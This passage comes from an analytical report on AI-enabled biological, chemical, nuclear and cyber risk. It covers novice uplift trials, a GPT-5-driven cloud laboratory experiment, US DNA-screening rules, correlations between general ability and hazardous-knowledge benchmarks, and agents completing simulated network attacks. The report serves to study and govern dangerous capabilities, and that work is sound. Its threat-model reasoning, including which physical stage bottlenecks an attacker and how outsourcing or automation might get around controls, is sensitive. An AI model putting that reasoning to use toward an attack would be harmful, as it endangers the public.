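Even if a newer model answers an old question correctly, the participant might still have failed with it, because they might have misunderstood the answer, distrusted it or met a new problem the next day. The analysis also calls for caution because SecureBio has argued publicly that people overrate inexperience as a barrier, and Nelly Mak worked on both that argument and this analysis. The counts from the notebooks are more persuasive than the general forecast that future trials could find greater uplift, because they are specific enough for others to check.

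### From chat assistance to agents

The participants in Active Site's trial asked questions and then acted on the answers themselves. An agent could do some of that work for them, so the trial's results apply better to some uses of agents than to others.

Trials of chat assistance probably understate how much agents can help with computer work. The wrong choices in the assembly task are an example. A chatbot had to reason about sequences that a beginner pasted into a conversation, whereas an agent could open the files, run ordinary biological software and check whether the pieces fit. The agents in ABC-Bench did well at designing DNA fragments under such conditions. Zhang and colleagues' finding that models often did better alone also supports this view. If a novice sometimes makes the result worse by steering badly or rejecting correct answers, a system that needs less steering removes part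 of the problem.

Laboratory work still depends on a person to carry out the steps and observe the results. Reilly and colleagues found that current agents also have difficulty choosing the next experiment after a failure. In their test, GPT-6 Astra took a median of five minutes per decision, compared with 35 minutes for Claude Opus 5.5, so a novice could ask for a new plan after every setback. That speed is of little use, though, if most of the plans are wrong and each takes days to try.

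Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because people may build easier interfaces on top of the models or connect them to automated equipment. In a commentary for METR, Righetti, who helped design the trial, adds that a trial measures the model together with the user's skill, and that users may take months to learn what a model can do. But he thinks the result should lower estimates of the danger from 2025 models, since benchmark scores had led most experts to expect a larger effect.

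### Trials with newer models

No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to be public. The best available evidence on those models is therefore indirect and consists of their scores on written and computer-based tests and their better answers to the questions that misled people in 2025. Neither shows how many beginners would complete the core sequence today.

Outside biology, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from November in which participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that trains AI models. METR randomly assigned them a newer model, Claude Fable 5, or an older one, Claude Opus 4.6, rather than withholding AI from one group. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

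That figure can't be applied to laboratory work, because a better model doesn't make cells grow faster. The trial's design could be used there, and it solves the growing problem of finding people who don't use AI. But comparing two models only shows what the newer one adds to the older one, so a biological trial would still need an internet-only group, or a reliable earlier result, to measure total uplift.

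A more informative trial would give three groups the same harmless laboratory tasks. One group would use the internet, one a chat model, and one an agent that can run biological software. Researchers would record the advice at each step and check it during the trial, so that they would not later mistake a failure caused by a wrong instruction for poor technique. Including people with some laboratory training would also test whether AI mainly amplifies existing skill.

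Such trials are inexpensive by the standards of AI companies. Righetti puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million and says adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. Time and skilled staff are harder to find. Four people worked on the project for more than a year, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Righetti proposes large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests used for each release still predict results with real people. A result that arrives after release can still help if the company controls the model and can tighten its safeguards, but it would come too late for a model whose parameters anyone can download.

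## Checking materials, equipment and automation

The novices in Active Site's trial did not have to find a laboratory, pay for it or explain why they wanted one. Someone planning real harm would have to arrange a laboratory and materials in secret. This supports an objection that doesn't depend on tacit knowledge: if lack of information was never the main obstacle to an attack, an AI system that makes knowledge easy to get leaves the harder obstacles in place.

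### What stays scarce when knowledge is free

Six limits would remain even if every relevant document were public.

| Limit | Why free knowledge doesn't remove it | What general ability might change |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled substances | Someone with legal control must still release them | Little, as long as the controls hold |
| Equipment | Machines are expensive and need upkeep | Access to another organisation's machines could replace ownership |
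| Money | Instructions don't pay for failed attempts | Better planning could mean fewer failures |
| Scale | A process that works in a small tube may fail in a large vessel | Adjustment could be faster, if the user can run the tests |
| Time | Cells grow and reactions finish at their own pace | Less time passes between experiments, but each takes as long as before |
| Risk of being caught | Purchases, visitors and accidents attract attention | A shorter project gives others less time to notice it |

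Each limit is tighter for some actors than for others. A state programme already has buildings and staff, while a lone amateur has neither. In the product model described earlier, any limit that AI doesn't ease still caps the chance of success, however good its advice becomes.

The limits also affect one another. Suppose that a secret project has a 3% chance of discovery each month (an invented figure). Its probability of staying hidden for two years is 0.97²⁴, or about 0.48. If better planning halves the time, the probability rises to about 0.69, even though AI has supplied no material or equipment. But if the faster route relies on outside firms whose staff double the monthly chance of discovery, the probability falls back to about 0.48.

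A limit on scale reduces deaths more than disruption. The 2001 anthrax letters infected 22 people in the United States and killed five, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Yet 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics, and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million.

Nobody can directly measure how well these limits would hold in the worst biological cases. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon". The evidence therefore comes from past attacks and experiments on harmless materials.

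### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the past case that people cite most often, because the cult had far more than a lone attacker could expect: money, its own premises and trained scientists, including the virologist whose failure Sandbrink discussed. Its attempts at biological weapons failed, but its chemical work produced sarin, a nerve gas. In 1995 its members released sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines during the morning rush hour, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

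Analysts disagree about what stopped the biological work. Sandbrink attributes it to a lack of understanding, whereas Ouagrham-Gormley points to organisation and secrecy, problems a chatbot would help with much less. Neither treats money or equipment as the main obstacle. Sceptics often cite the case, but it therefore counts against the simplest version of their argument, that materials are always the main constraint.

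They also disagree about what the sarin attack implies for AI. Several people who work on biological risk told The Irish Times that they worry AI could lower the barriers for similar groups. The attack shows that a private group can overcome the material limits on a chemical weapon. But a nerve gas doesn't spread from one victim to the next, so the harm depends on how much the attackers make and how well they release it. Advice can improve their plans for both, but they still have to do the physical work.

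The case of one wealthy cult is also weak evidence of how a poor group would fare. If AI mainly replaces expertise, it would most help groups that already have the money and premises but lack the right scientist, and few groups fit that description.

### The reply that ability eases material limits too

People who take the danger more seriously answer that the materials and equipment a project needs are not fixed. A system with high general ability could plan a project that wastes less, divide the work so that legitimate firms do part of it, or control machines that replace skilled workers. If so, whether the premise about buying or automating whatever is left holds depends partly on the system's ability.

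There is some evidence that violent groups use AI for practical work. The Irish Times describes University of Cambridge research, published in July 2026, on how militants of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, used several AI systems for combat operations and weapons engineering as well as propaganda. This doesn't show how much the systems improved the results. Boko Haram also had fighters and weapons before it used AI, so the case is weak evidence about groups that start without such resources.

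Someone who lacks equipment can outsource the work, but then they depend on other people. A firm that does part of the work has its own staff, records and legal duties, and it can ask what the work is for. Automation creates a similar dependence, since most people would have to rent time in someone else's automated laboratory.

### GPT-5 in a remote laboratory

The most detailed public test of such automation is an experiment that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston, where robots carry out experiments that people specify through software. They wanted to make a harmless fluorescent protein more cheaply using cell-free protein synthesis, which relies on machinery extracted from cells instead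 of growing living ones. The many ingredients interact, so finding a cheap recipe takes a lot of trial and error.

GPT-5 proposed a batch of recipes, software checked that the robots could make them, and the robots mixed the ingredients and measured the protein. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next batch. Over six months the system tested more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. The six main rounds accounted for about 29,500 of the recipes and 480 of the plates. The cost of ingredients per gram of protein fell to $422, from the previous record of $698.

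The record recipe cost $1,676 per litre of mixture and yielded 2.4 grams of protein per litre, or $698 a gram. The new recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre at $422 a gram, so a litre cost about $1,283. The better yield and the cheaper mixture therefore contributed about equally to the lower cost per gram.

Most of the saving per litre came from using less cell extract and less DNA, the two most expensive ingredients. The laboratory's standard procedure used the same reduced amounts of both, so this part of the saving appears to have come from how people set up the experiment. GPT-5's main achievement was finding combinations of the other ingredients that kept the yield high.

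The biggest jump in performance came in the fourth round. Until then, GPT-5 had relied on its stored knowledge and the results of earlier rounds. The researchers now gave it internet access, a computer, data-analysis tools, fuller experimental records and the paper in which Michael Jewett's team described the result it was trying to beat. Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the cell extract at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the jump came from each change. Separating the effects would have required testing the new tools with the old materials and the new materials without the new tools.

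*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Jewett told *Nature* the winning recipe was "broadly similar" to his own. He added that it is hard to know how much his team's published work helped. Before GPT-5 had the paper or the internet, it suggested replacing an expensive group of ingredients with cheaper ones, a change that had been central to Jewett's record. This is a better sign of its own contribution, though it beat the record only after the other improvements.

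### What people still did

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work still needed experienced operators. Between them, Smith and colleagues and Buntz describe a long list of human tasks:

- People chose the scientific problem, the measure of success and the limits within which GPT-5 could design experiments.
- Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions that controlled the robots.
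- They made the cell extract, arranged the supply of DNA, and loaded and unloaded materials.
- When GPT-5's notes pointed out that identical samples gave very different results, staff changed the stock solutions and tested them by hand.
- They bought the extra ingredients that GPT-5 requested, where a supplier sold them. Most of the enzymes it suggested were not for sale.
- They retested the best recipes by hand in small tubes.

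The last task matters because the $422 figure comes from those tubes. In the small wells that the robots used, the same recipe yielded 0.29 grams a litre, about a tenth of the yield in the tubes. The researchers think the difference is probably due to how much oxygen reaches the mixture. A recipe that works well in one container can therefore work poorly in another, and the same problem limits scaling up.

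Only two of the 480 plates had a fundamental design flaw, but that low error rate also depended on people. The researchers asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed because the checking software rejected some before they reached the robots. A user without that software would have had to find those errors alone.

The results may not extend far beyond the test case. OpenAI notes that the record covers one protein and one production system. When the researchers used one of the top recipes to make 12 other proteins, only six appeared in amounts a standard test could detect.

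The experiment supports part of the reply. GPT-5 and the robots took over much of the design and repetitive labour, and the last three rounds took only two months. However, Smith and colleagues report that supplies, rather than staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in an automated laboratory. Automation had shifted the bottleneck from labour towards materials. The experiment also relied on a company that owned the robots, knew what the experiment was for and approved every kind of instruction the robots could carry out.

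GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and a newer agent might write the robots' instructions or diagnose a faulty stock solution by itself. It would still need a supplier for the enzymes. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told Buntz she doubts that biology will ever stop needing laboratory experiments. Her company sells laboratory services, so she has an interest in that being true, but her own experiment supports her view so far.

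### Why controls might move to the physical step

If an agent can find information, fill gaps in it and operate software, safeguards on information become less reliable. A control on a physical step doesn't depend on whether the customer learned a design from a book, a chatbot or an agent's own reasoning. Righetti and colleagues therefore recommend DNA screening and oversight of cloud laboratories. They expect someone with a coding agent to find both harder to defeat than data filtering or a model's refusals, but they want developers to keep those defences too.

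Synthetic DNA is the usual example. Suppliers turn a sequence in a computer file into a physical molecule, and *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) calls this step the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists. A supplier compares each order with sequences linked to pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (Gammack) describes this process from inside a company that sells DNA.

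A control at this point can offset improvements in knowledge elsewhere. In case A of the earlier worked example, AI raised the overall probability of success from 0.031 to 0.182. Cutting the probability of success at one of the two physical stages from 0.5 to 0.05 would lower the overall figure to 0.018, less than it was before AI. This holds only if the actor has no other way through that stage, and screening synthetic DNA does not help against a hazard that doesn't involve it.

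Screening seems to be good value. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a UK analysis that puts the security benefit at about £3.50 for every £1 spent. Such estimates are rough because they depend on how often attacks would occur without screening, and there are almost no past cases from which to estimate that.

The software also needs constant upkeep. A 2025 study in *Science* found a weakness in it, and screening companies issued fixes before the study appeared.

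### The US rules of November 2026

For most of its history, nucleic acid screening in the United States was voluntary. Scientists made poliovirus chemically in 2002, which showed that nucleic acid synthesis could be misused, and private companies took the first precautions (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). The government issued its first full guidance in 2010. In 2024 the White House told scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed its framework. A presidential order of May 2025 called for replacing that framework.

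The White House published that replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, describes it in detail in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The same |
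| Checks on suppliers | Suppliers vouched for themselves | Suppliers need certification, and a federal agency tests them and their screening systems |
| Benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory | Rules covered their sale | Machines must also refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Suspicious orders | The government asked suppliers to report them | Screening systems also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |

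The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is responsible for the tests and will also write the standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern. Suppliers must verify their customers' identities and keep records for at least eight years. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution. The policy takes effect in stages and applies in full from October 2027.

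*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays reactions that *Science* collected from experts, who gave the policy qualified approval. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress, but he questioned whether NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to make misuse harder and to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one tool among many. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in both natural and deliberate epidemics.

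The main dispute is over who must comply. The policy is enforced through federal funding, so it doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Esvelt hopes suppliers will choose to screen every customer anyway. Gammack explains that many might not, because screening costs money and delays orders, and a supplier that skips it may win the sale. Responsible suppliers therefore have a commercial reason, as well as a security one, to want the same rules for everyone.

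Bills in Congress would go further. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes one from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require screening by every supplier selling to US customers, with audits and adversarial tests. NTI wants Congress to combine the House and Senate bills and pass the result early in 2027. A law would last longer than the November policy, which a future president could revise. That policy also makes NIST's duties depend on available funds.

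US rules apply only within the country, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep selling to American customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a goal that by 2030 more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines will screen both orders and customers. They also want DNA to remain cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers, since a control that slows ordinary biology would soon lose support.

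### Oversight of remote laboratories

Policy on remote laboratories is much less developed. The November policy, as NTI describes it, regulates purchases of DNA and the machines that make it, but sets no similar duties for laboratories that run experiments for customers.

The same approach could work at an automated laboratory, which could verify who its customers are, review the purpose of their experiments and keep records for investigators. Ginkgo's software already checked GPT-5's designs before they reached the robots and blocked any the robots couldn't carry out. It didn't check whether the experiments were safe, but a safety review could be added at the same point. Reviewing experiments would be harder than screening DNA, because a laboratory has no equivalent of a list of sequences to check against and must judge what a series of steps is meant to achieve.

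Such oversight would cover only laboratories that serve outside customers. A government or a wealthy group could build its own, and the US Treasury has begun to treat that as a security concern. Its proposed rule of October 2026 would bar Americans from certain deals with foreign parties working on sensitive technologies. These include laboratory automation and cloud-laboratory infrastructure, according to The National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*. The rule would affect who can build these laboratories with American money, but would not require existing laboratories to check what their customers are doing.

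## Checking whether danger rises with general ability

Controls on DNA and laboratories work the same way whichever AI system a customer has used. Rules for the AI systems themselves are harder to target, because they usually rest on the assumption that a generally more capable model is also more dangerous. Researchers can check this assumption by giving many models the same ordinary tests, combining each model's results into one general score, and plotting that score against the model's score on a hazard-related test. If the points lie close to a rising line, models with higher general scores also tend to do better on the hazard-related test.

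Models far from the line also deserve attention, because one well below it may have missed some of the relevant training data and one well above it may have had special training. The plot usually omits biological AI models because they can't answer ordinary exam questions, so the method leaves out the narrow systems most likely to depart from the pattern.

### The 2024 correlations

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, carried out the best-known analysis of this kind. They wanted to know how many supposed tests of AI safety merely measure general ability, so that a company could present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. They compared 26 chat models on 12 general tests, including mathematics, reading, common sense and medical exam questions. After putting all the results on a common scale, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that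 best separates the models:

general score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's standardised result on one test, and each w is the weight of that test. The resulting score captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. So models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, which makes it reasonable to speak of general ability. No single score of this kind can describe the other 29%.

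The researchers then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the general score and each safety test. With n models and no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two measures. A correlation of 1 means that the models rank in the same order on both measures, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Ren and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the WMDP questions. They counted a high score as bad for safety, so their correlations are negative. The table reverses the signs, so a positive number means that more capable models tend to answer more of the WMDP questions correctly.

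| WMDP subject | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

These correlations are high. For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two US college entrance exams designed to measure similar things, correlate at 0.815. Resistance to attempts to get round a model's safeguards had a much weaker relation to general ability, so the high correlations were not inevitable. They also found that intuition is a poor guide to which tests will track general ability, which is a good reason to measure the relation for each hazard.

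They conclude that a model's potential for weaponisation increases significantly as it becomes more capable. The data support a narrower claim about knowledge. WMDP and several of the general tests use multiple-choice questions, so skill at the format may account for some of the correlation. The analysis also didn't measure whether a model could carry out a task or help a person do so.

### What a high correlation leaves open

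The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained would sit well below the line, because filtering clearly lowered their scores on the biology questions but barely changed their general ability. The models in the 2024 analysis probably learned from broad collections of web text that still contained much of the kind of material the filtering removed. A bigger training run on such text improves both general ability and knowledge of biology, so the two scores rise together. The correlation may therefore reflect how developers have usually chosen their data, and different choices could weaken it.

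The wide range of models also made the correlation higher. The weakest chat model listed had about half a billion parameters and a general score of −7.56, while the strongest scored 4.85. It is easy to predict which of those two would answer more biology questions correctly, but regulators more often have to compare strong models with similar scores.

If the correlation is 0.88 across all models and the scatter around the line is the same everywhere, it falls to about 0.42 among models that cover only a quarter of the full spread in general ability. A measure that reliably separates a tiny model from a leading one may therefore be little help in predicting which of two leading models is better at a hazard-related task.

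The analysis is also old, since its two highest-scoring listed models were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B. Repeating it would require either general tests that still separate the best models or an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale. It would also require hazard-related tests that go beyond exam questions.

### The objection from jaggedness

A general score combines a model's abilities into one number, but a harmful project needs particular abilities. Because a model's abilities are uneven, it can be excellent at the tasks that determine its general score and poor at a stage the project requires.

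OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In November 2026, OpenAI tested the same model on BioBasicsBench, which has 100 routine laboratory tasks and is introduced in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. OpenAI points out that earlier tests relied on images chosen for scientific papers, whereas daily laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations.

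A Chinese news report, DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), gives the results. OpenAI drew the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, an enzyme design company. Models received pictures of bacterial colonies, microscope images, instrument readings and gels, which show DNA fragments as bands sorted by size. They had to read the data, spot errors and judge whether the evidence was strong enough to support a conclusion. With extended reasoning enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 66.7%. The newer model closed about 41% of the gap between the older model's score and a perfect score.

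Percentages on different tests can't be compared directly, so the gap between 98% and 66.7% means little by itself. The individual mistakes are more informative. In one task, GPT-6 Astra correctly saw that the bands formed two patterns but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony. In another, which involved counting colonies on a plate, it missed some and counted empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. OpenAI says the model still needs to improve at reading images, checking experimental controls and applying the context of an experiment.

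These are errors in looking and matching, which most general tests barely cover. They matter because a wrong choice early in laboratory work can waste all the work that follows. But the large gain over the previous model also supports the opposing view, that routine laboratory skills improve along with general ability.

A single score can also obscure uneven performance. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* describes MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems based on published drug research. GPT-6 Astra earned 83.3% of the available credit overall and 95.4% for reconstructing molecules from drawings, but only about half the credit for choosing compounds and for predicting their numerical properties. The parts have different scoring rules, so the exact difference is uncertain. Still, someone who saw only the overall score would expect the model to be much better at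 choosing what to test next than it is. Similarly, the agents studied by Reilly and colleagues interpreted laboratory records better than they chose the next step.

A general index may measure very little of this kind of judgement. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) observes that research is rarely like answering a single factual question, because scientists must reconcile conflicting results and decide what to do under uncertainty. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes another test of such decisions, in computational biology. Both tests exist because simpler questions mostly don't measure these abilities.

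### Seven models in two automated laboratories

AI Scientists' Last Exam, a benchmark published two days after BioBasicsBench, examined jaggedness on real equipment. According to DeepTech, an international team connected seven models to two automated laboratories. Each model proposed an experiment, machines carried it out, and the model used the measurements to plan the next one. The machines ran 4,079 experiments using harmless solutions, with goals such as mixing ingredients to match a colour.

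Most of the recipe tasks allowed only 12 rounds, and the models seldom met the strict standard. At the Sydney laboratory, 3 of 54 runs succeeded with four ingredients and none of 54 with eight. The models did much better in simulation. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for finding recipes in simulated experiments and 16.46 in real ones, yet it had the highest overall score among the models that completed every part of the laboratory test. Judging these models by simulated work would have greatly overstated what any of them could do with a machine.

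No model led in all four areas the team measured. Gemini was the best at improving recipes in the laboratory, but it didn't recover in any of its three runs where the equipment began to dispense the wrong amounts without warning. Across all the models, 12 of 20 such runs recovered. Three runs are too few to establish a weakness, since a model with the average recovery rate would fail all three about 6% of the time.

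The run records show that both models noticed the inconsistent results, but the task required more than that. Claude repeated an old recipe, saw that the result had changed and concluded that the system had shifted. But it kept mixing measurements from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi saw a similar inconsistency, put it down to noise and never recovered.

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.53 for finding recipes in simulation, but only 24.98 on a related simulated task that required it to reach a target without ever producing results in a forbidden range. No model completed the second task without a violation. These two tasks are far more alike than mathematics and colony counting, so the gap between their scores is better evidence of jaggedness, although the scoring rules again differ.

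### Equal averages, unequal danger

The product model described earlier shows why uneven skills matter so much. In an invented example, two systems must each complete five stages to succeed.

| Invented system | Chance of success at each stage | Average | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.168 |
| Uneven | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.6, 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.026 |

The two systems have the same average, but the even one succeeds about 6.5 times as often. An evaluator who looked only at the average would rate them equally dangerous, and one who tested only the first three stages would rate the uneven system more dangerous.

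The same rise in the average score can also come with either a small or a large rise in overall success. If the developer of the uneven system raises its first three stages from 0.95 to 1, the average rises to 0.73 and overall success rises from 0.026 to 0.03. If the developer instead raises only the weakest stage, from 0.05 to 0.2, the average again rises to 0.73, but overall success rises to 0.103, four times its starting value.

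An average does set an upper limit on the overall success rate, because for a given average, the product is largest when all the stages are equal. Five stages that average 0.3, for example, can't give an overall rate above 0.3⁵, or about 0.002. A low average is therefore better evidence of safety than a high average is of danger. This holds only if the evaluator has measured the stages that matter and nobody else can help with them.

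### Whether the gaps close

Someone who favours a general measure can reply, with good evidence, that weak spots are temporary. One MedChemBench problem required models to assemble a molecule while preserving a ring of 18 atoms. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all ten attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten. An evaluator who had treated GPT-5.6 Sol's failure as a lasting barrier would have been wrong.

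Users can also make up for a model's gaps without waiting for a better model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a discussion among more than 50 experts, several of whom stressed that capability often comes from whole systems. Users can link tools together or move from one model to another.

In the invented example, a human helper can make the uneven system the more dangerous one. Suppose a person who succeeds 70% of the time takes over the last stage. The uneven system's overall success rate rises from 0.026 to 0.36, more than twice that of the even system, which stays at 0.168 because it already succeeded at that stage 70% of the time. Uneven ability therefore protects mainly against users who lack the skill the system is missing.

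A second tool can sometimes replace the helper. In *SlowLab*, Feng (2026) tested three low-cost language-model agents in simulated greenhouses, giving each one year to find a good way to grow a crop. The agents ended up close to a standard grower's setting and clearly behind Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses earlier results to choose the next trial. An agent that can write code could presumably run that method itself and remove much of its disadvantage.

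The timing of the help matters, however. When Feng applied other methods to the evidence a campaign had already collected, the resulting recommendations were not significantly better. The agents had started in the wrong place and tried the wrong experiments, and better analysis at the end couldn't fix that. The user or the agent would have to know from the start that the agent needed the tool. The study tested cheap models in a simulation, so leading agents might plan better without help.

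A general measure of ability doesn't predict the order in which gaps close. The table below compares the same two OpenAI models on six tests. The last four results come from the company's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, discussed earlier.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | 58.2% | 83.3% |
| BioBasicsBench | 43.8% | 66.7% |
| Effects of changes in a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 |
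| Virus shells for gene therapy | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Interactions between viruses and animal cells | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| World Class Biology | 67.6% | 61.6% |

GPT-6 Astra gained more than 20 points on two tests, showed no change on two and scored lower on one. All six tests concern biology or chemistry, so even a specialist index covering the whole field would have hidden these differences. The two tests with no change required predictions of unpublished measurements, so missing data may be the obstacle there.

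Results for the next flagship were also mixed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the new model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. It also did slightly better on a test about human pathogens, but worse on a molecular biology test and on World Class Biology. SecureBio left refused questions out of these scores, so if the two models refused different questions, a difference of a few points could reflect which questions were scored rather than ability.

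Three models from one company are too few to establish or refute a correlation. Their results are consistent with the arithmetic on narrow ranges, in which general scores separate models well when they are far apart in ability but poorly when they are close. The experts at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting were similarly cautious. In their summary, they warn policymakers against assuming that impressive answers translate into real capability or that today's bottlenecks will hold.

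### Why a correlation can't locate the danger

A regulator could not set a threshold from a correlation alone, even a perfect one. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so it stays the same however large or small the danger is. The invented figures below show the chance that a user succeeds in causing each of two harms with models of increasing general ability.

| General score | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
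|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm X | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Harm Y | 1% | 2% | 5% | 30% | 60% |

Both harms have a rank correlation of exactly 1 with the general score. If a government regards a 10% chance as intolerable, harm Y becomes intolerable at a general score between 60 and 70. Harm X never comes close to 10%, so a threshold of 65 aimed at harm X would burden developers without preventing anything.

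The sudden rise in harm Y is what we would expect if one weak stage had been limiting overall success. If the uneven system's last stage improves from 0.05 to 0.6, its average rises only from 0.7 to 0.81, but its overall success rises twelvefold, from 0.026 to 0.31. Such a jump would be hard to predict from the trend across earlier models.

To locate such a point, researchers have to measure success itself at several levels of general ability. WMDP scores aren't enough, because nobody knows what chance of causing harm corresponds to a score of 60% or 80%. Active Site's trial comes closer, but it provides only one data point, for models from mid-2025. Repeating the same tasks with newer models would begin to show how success changes with ability, though researchers would need at least three data points to tell a steady rise from a sudden one.

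The curve would also move if conditions outside the model changed. If DNA screening made one physical stage ten times less likely to succeed, the other stages together would have to become ten times more likely to succeed to restore the original overall chance. A danger would therefore begin at a higher general score in a country with effective screening than in one without it, even if people in both used the same model.

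## Comparing cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear hazards

The five premises hold to different degrees for different hazards, because people using the same model can face very different obstacles. Someone attacking a computer network needs little more than a computer, while someone who wants a nuclear weapon needs a material that hardly anyone outside a government can make.

| Premise | Cyber attack | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Nuclear weapons |
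|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can find or work out the information | Holds: most methods are public, and agents can discover others | Holds for published methods, but not for unreleased measurements | Mostly holds: much of the science is old and public | Holds for basic principles, but not for test data |
| General skill is enough to use it | Strong support | Strong for computer work, weaker for choosing experiments | Plausible, with little public evidence | Partly: the known example involved trained physicists |
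| Troubleshooting replaces experience | Holds where feedback is quick | **Weakest premise for novices:** the main trial was inconclusive | Doubtful for physical work | Doubtful for industrial work |
| Ability carries over from harmless work | Strong support | Plausible, but tested mostly on proxy tasks | Plausible, with little public evidence | No public test |
| The user can buy or automate the rest | **Weakest premise:** attackers must still get in and avoid detection | Partly: depends on controls on DNA and laboratories | **Weakest premise:** attackers need controlled substances in quantity | **Weakest premise:** attackers need fissile material |
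| Verdict | Largely a general-capability hazard, because agents can do most of the work | Mixed: computer work follows general ability, but laboratory work may not | Limited mainly by materials, so better advice adds less | Limited mainly by materials, so advice alone adds very little |

Published tests support the conclusions about cyber and biological hazards. The conclusions about chemical and nuclear hazards rest mainly on history and physical limits, because governments and companies release few test results in those fields.

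### Tests on simulated networks

The claim is strongest for cyber attacks, because security researchers publish many of their methods, the work is digital, and an agent can usually tell within seconds whether a step has worked.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

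| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy, a better-secured company | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
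| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

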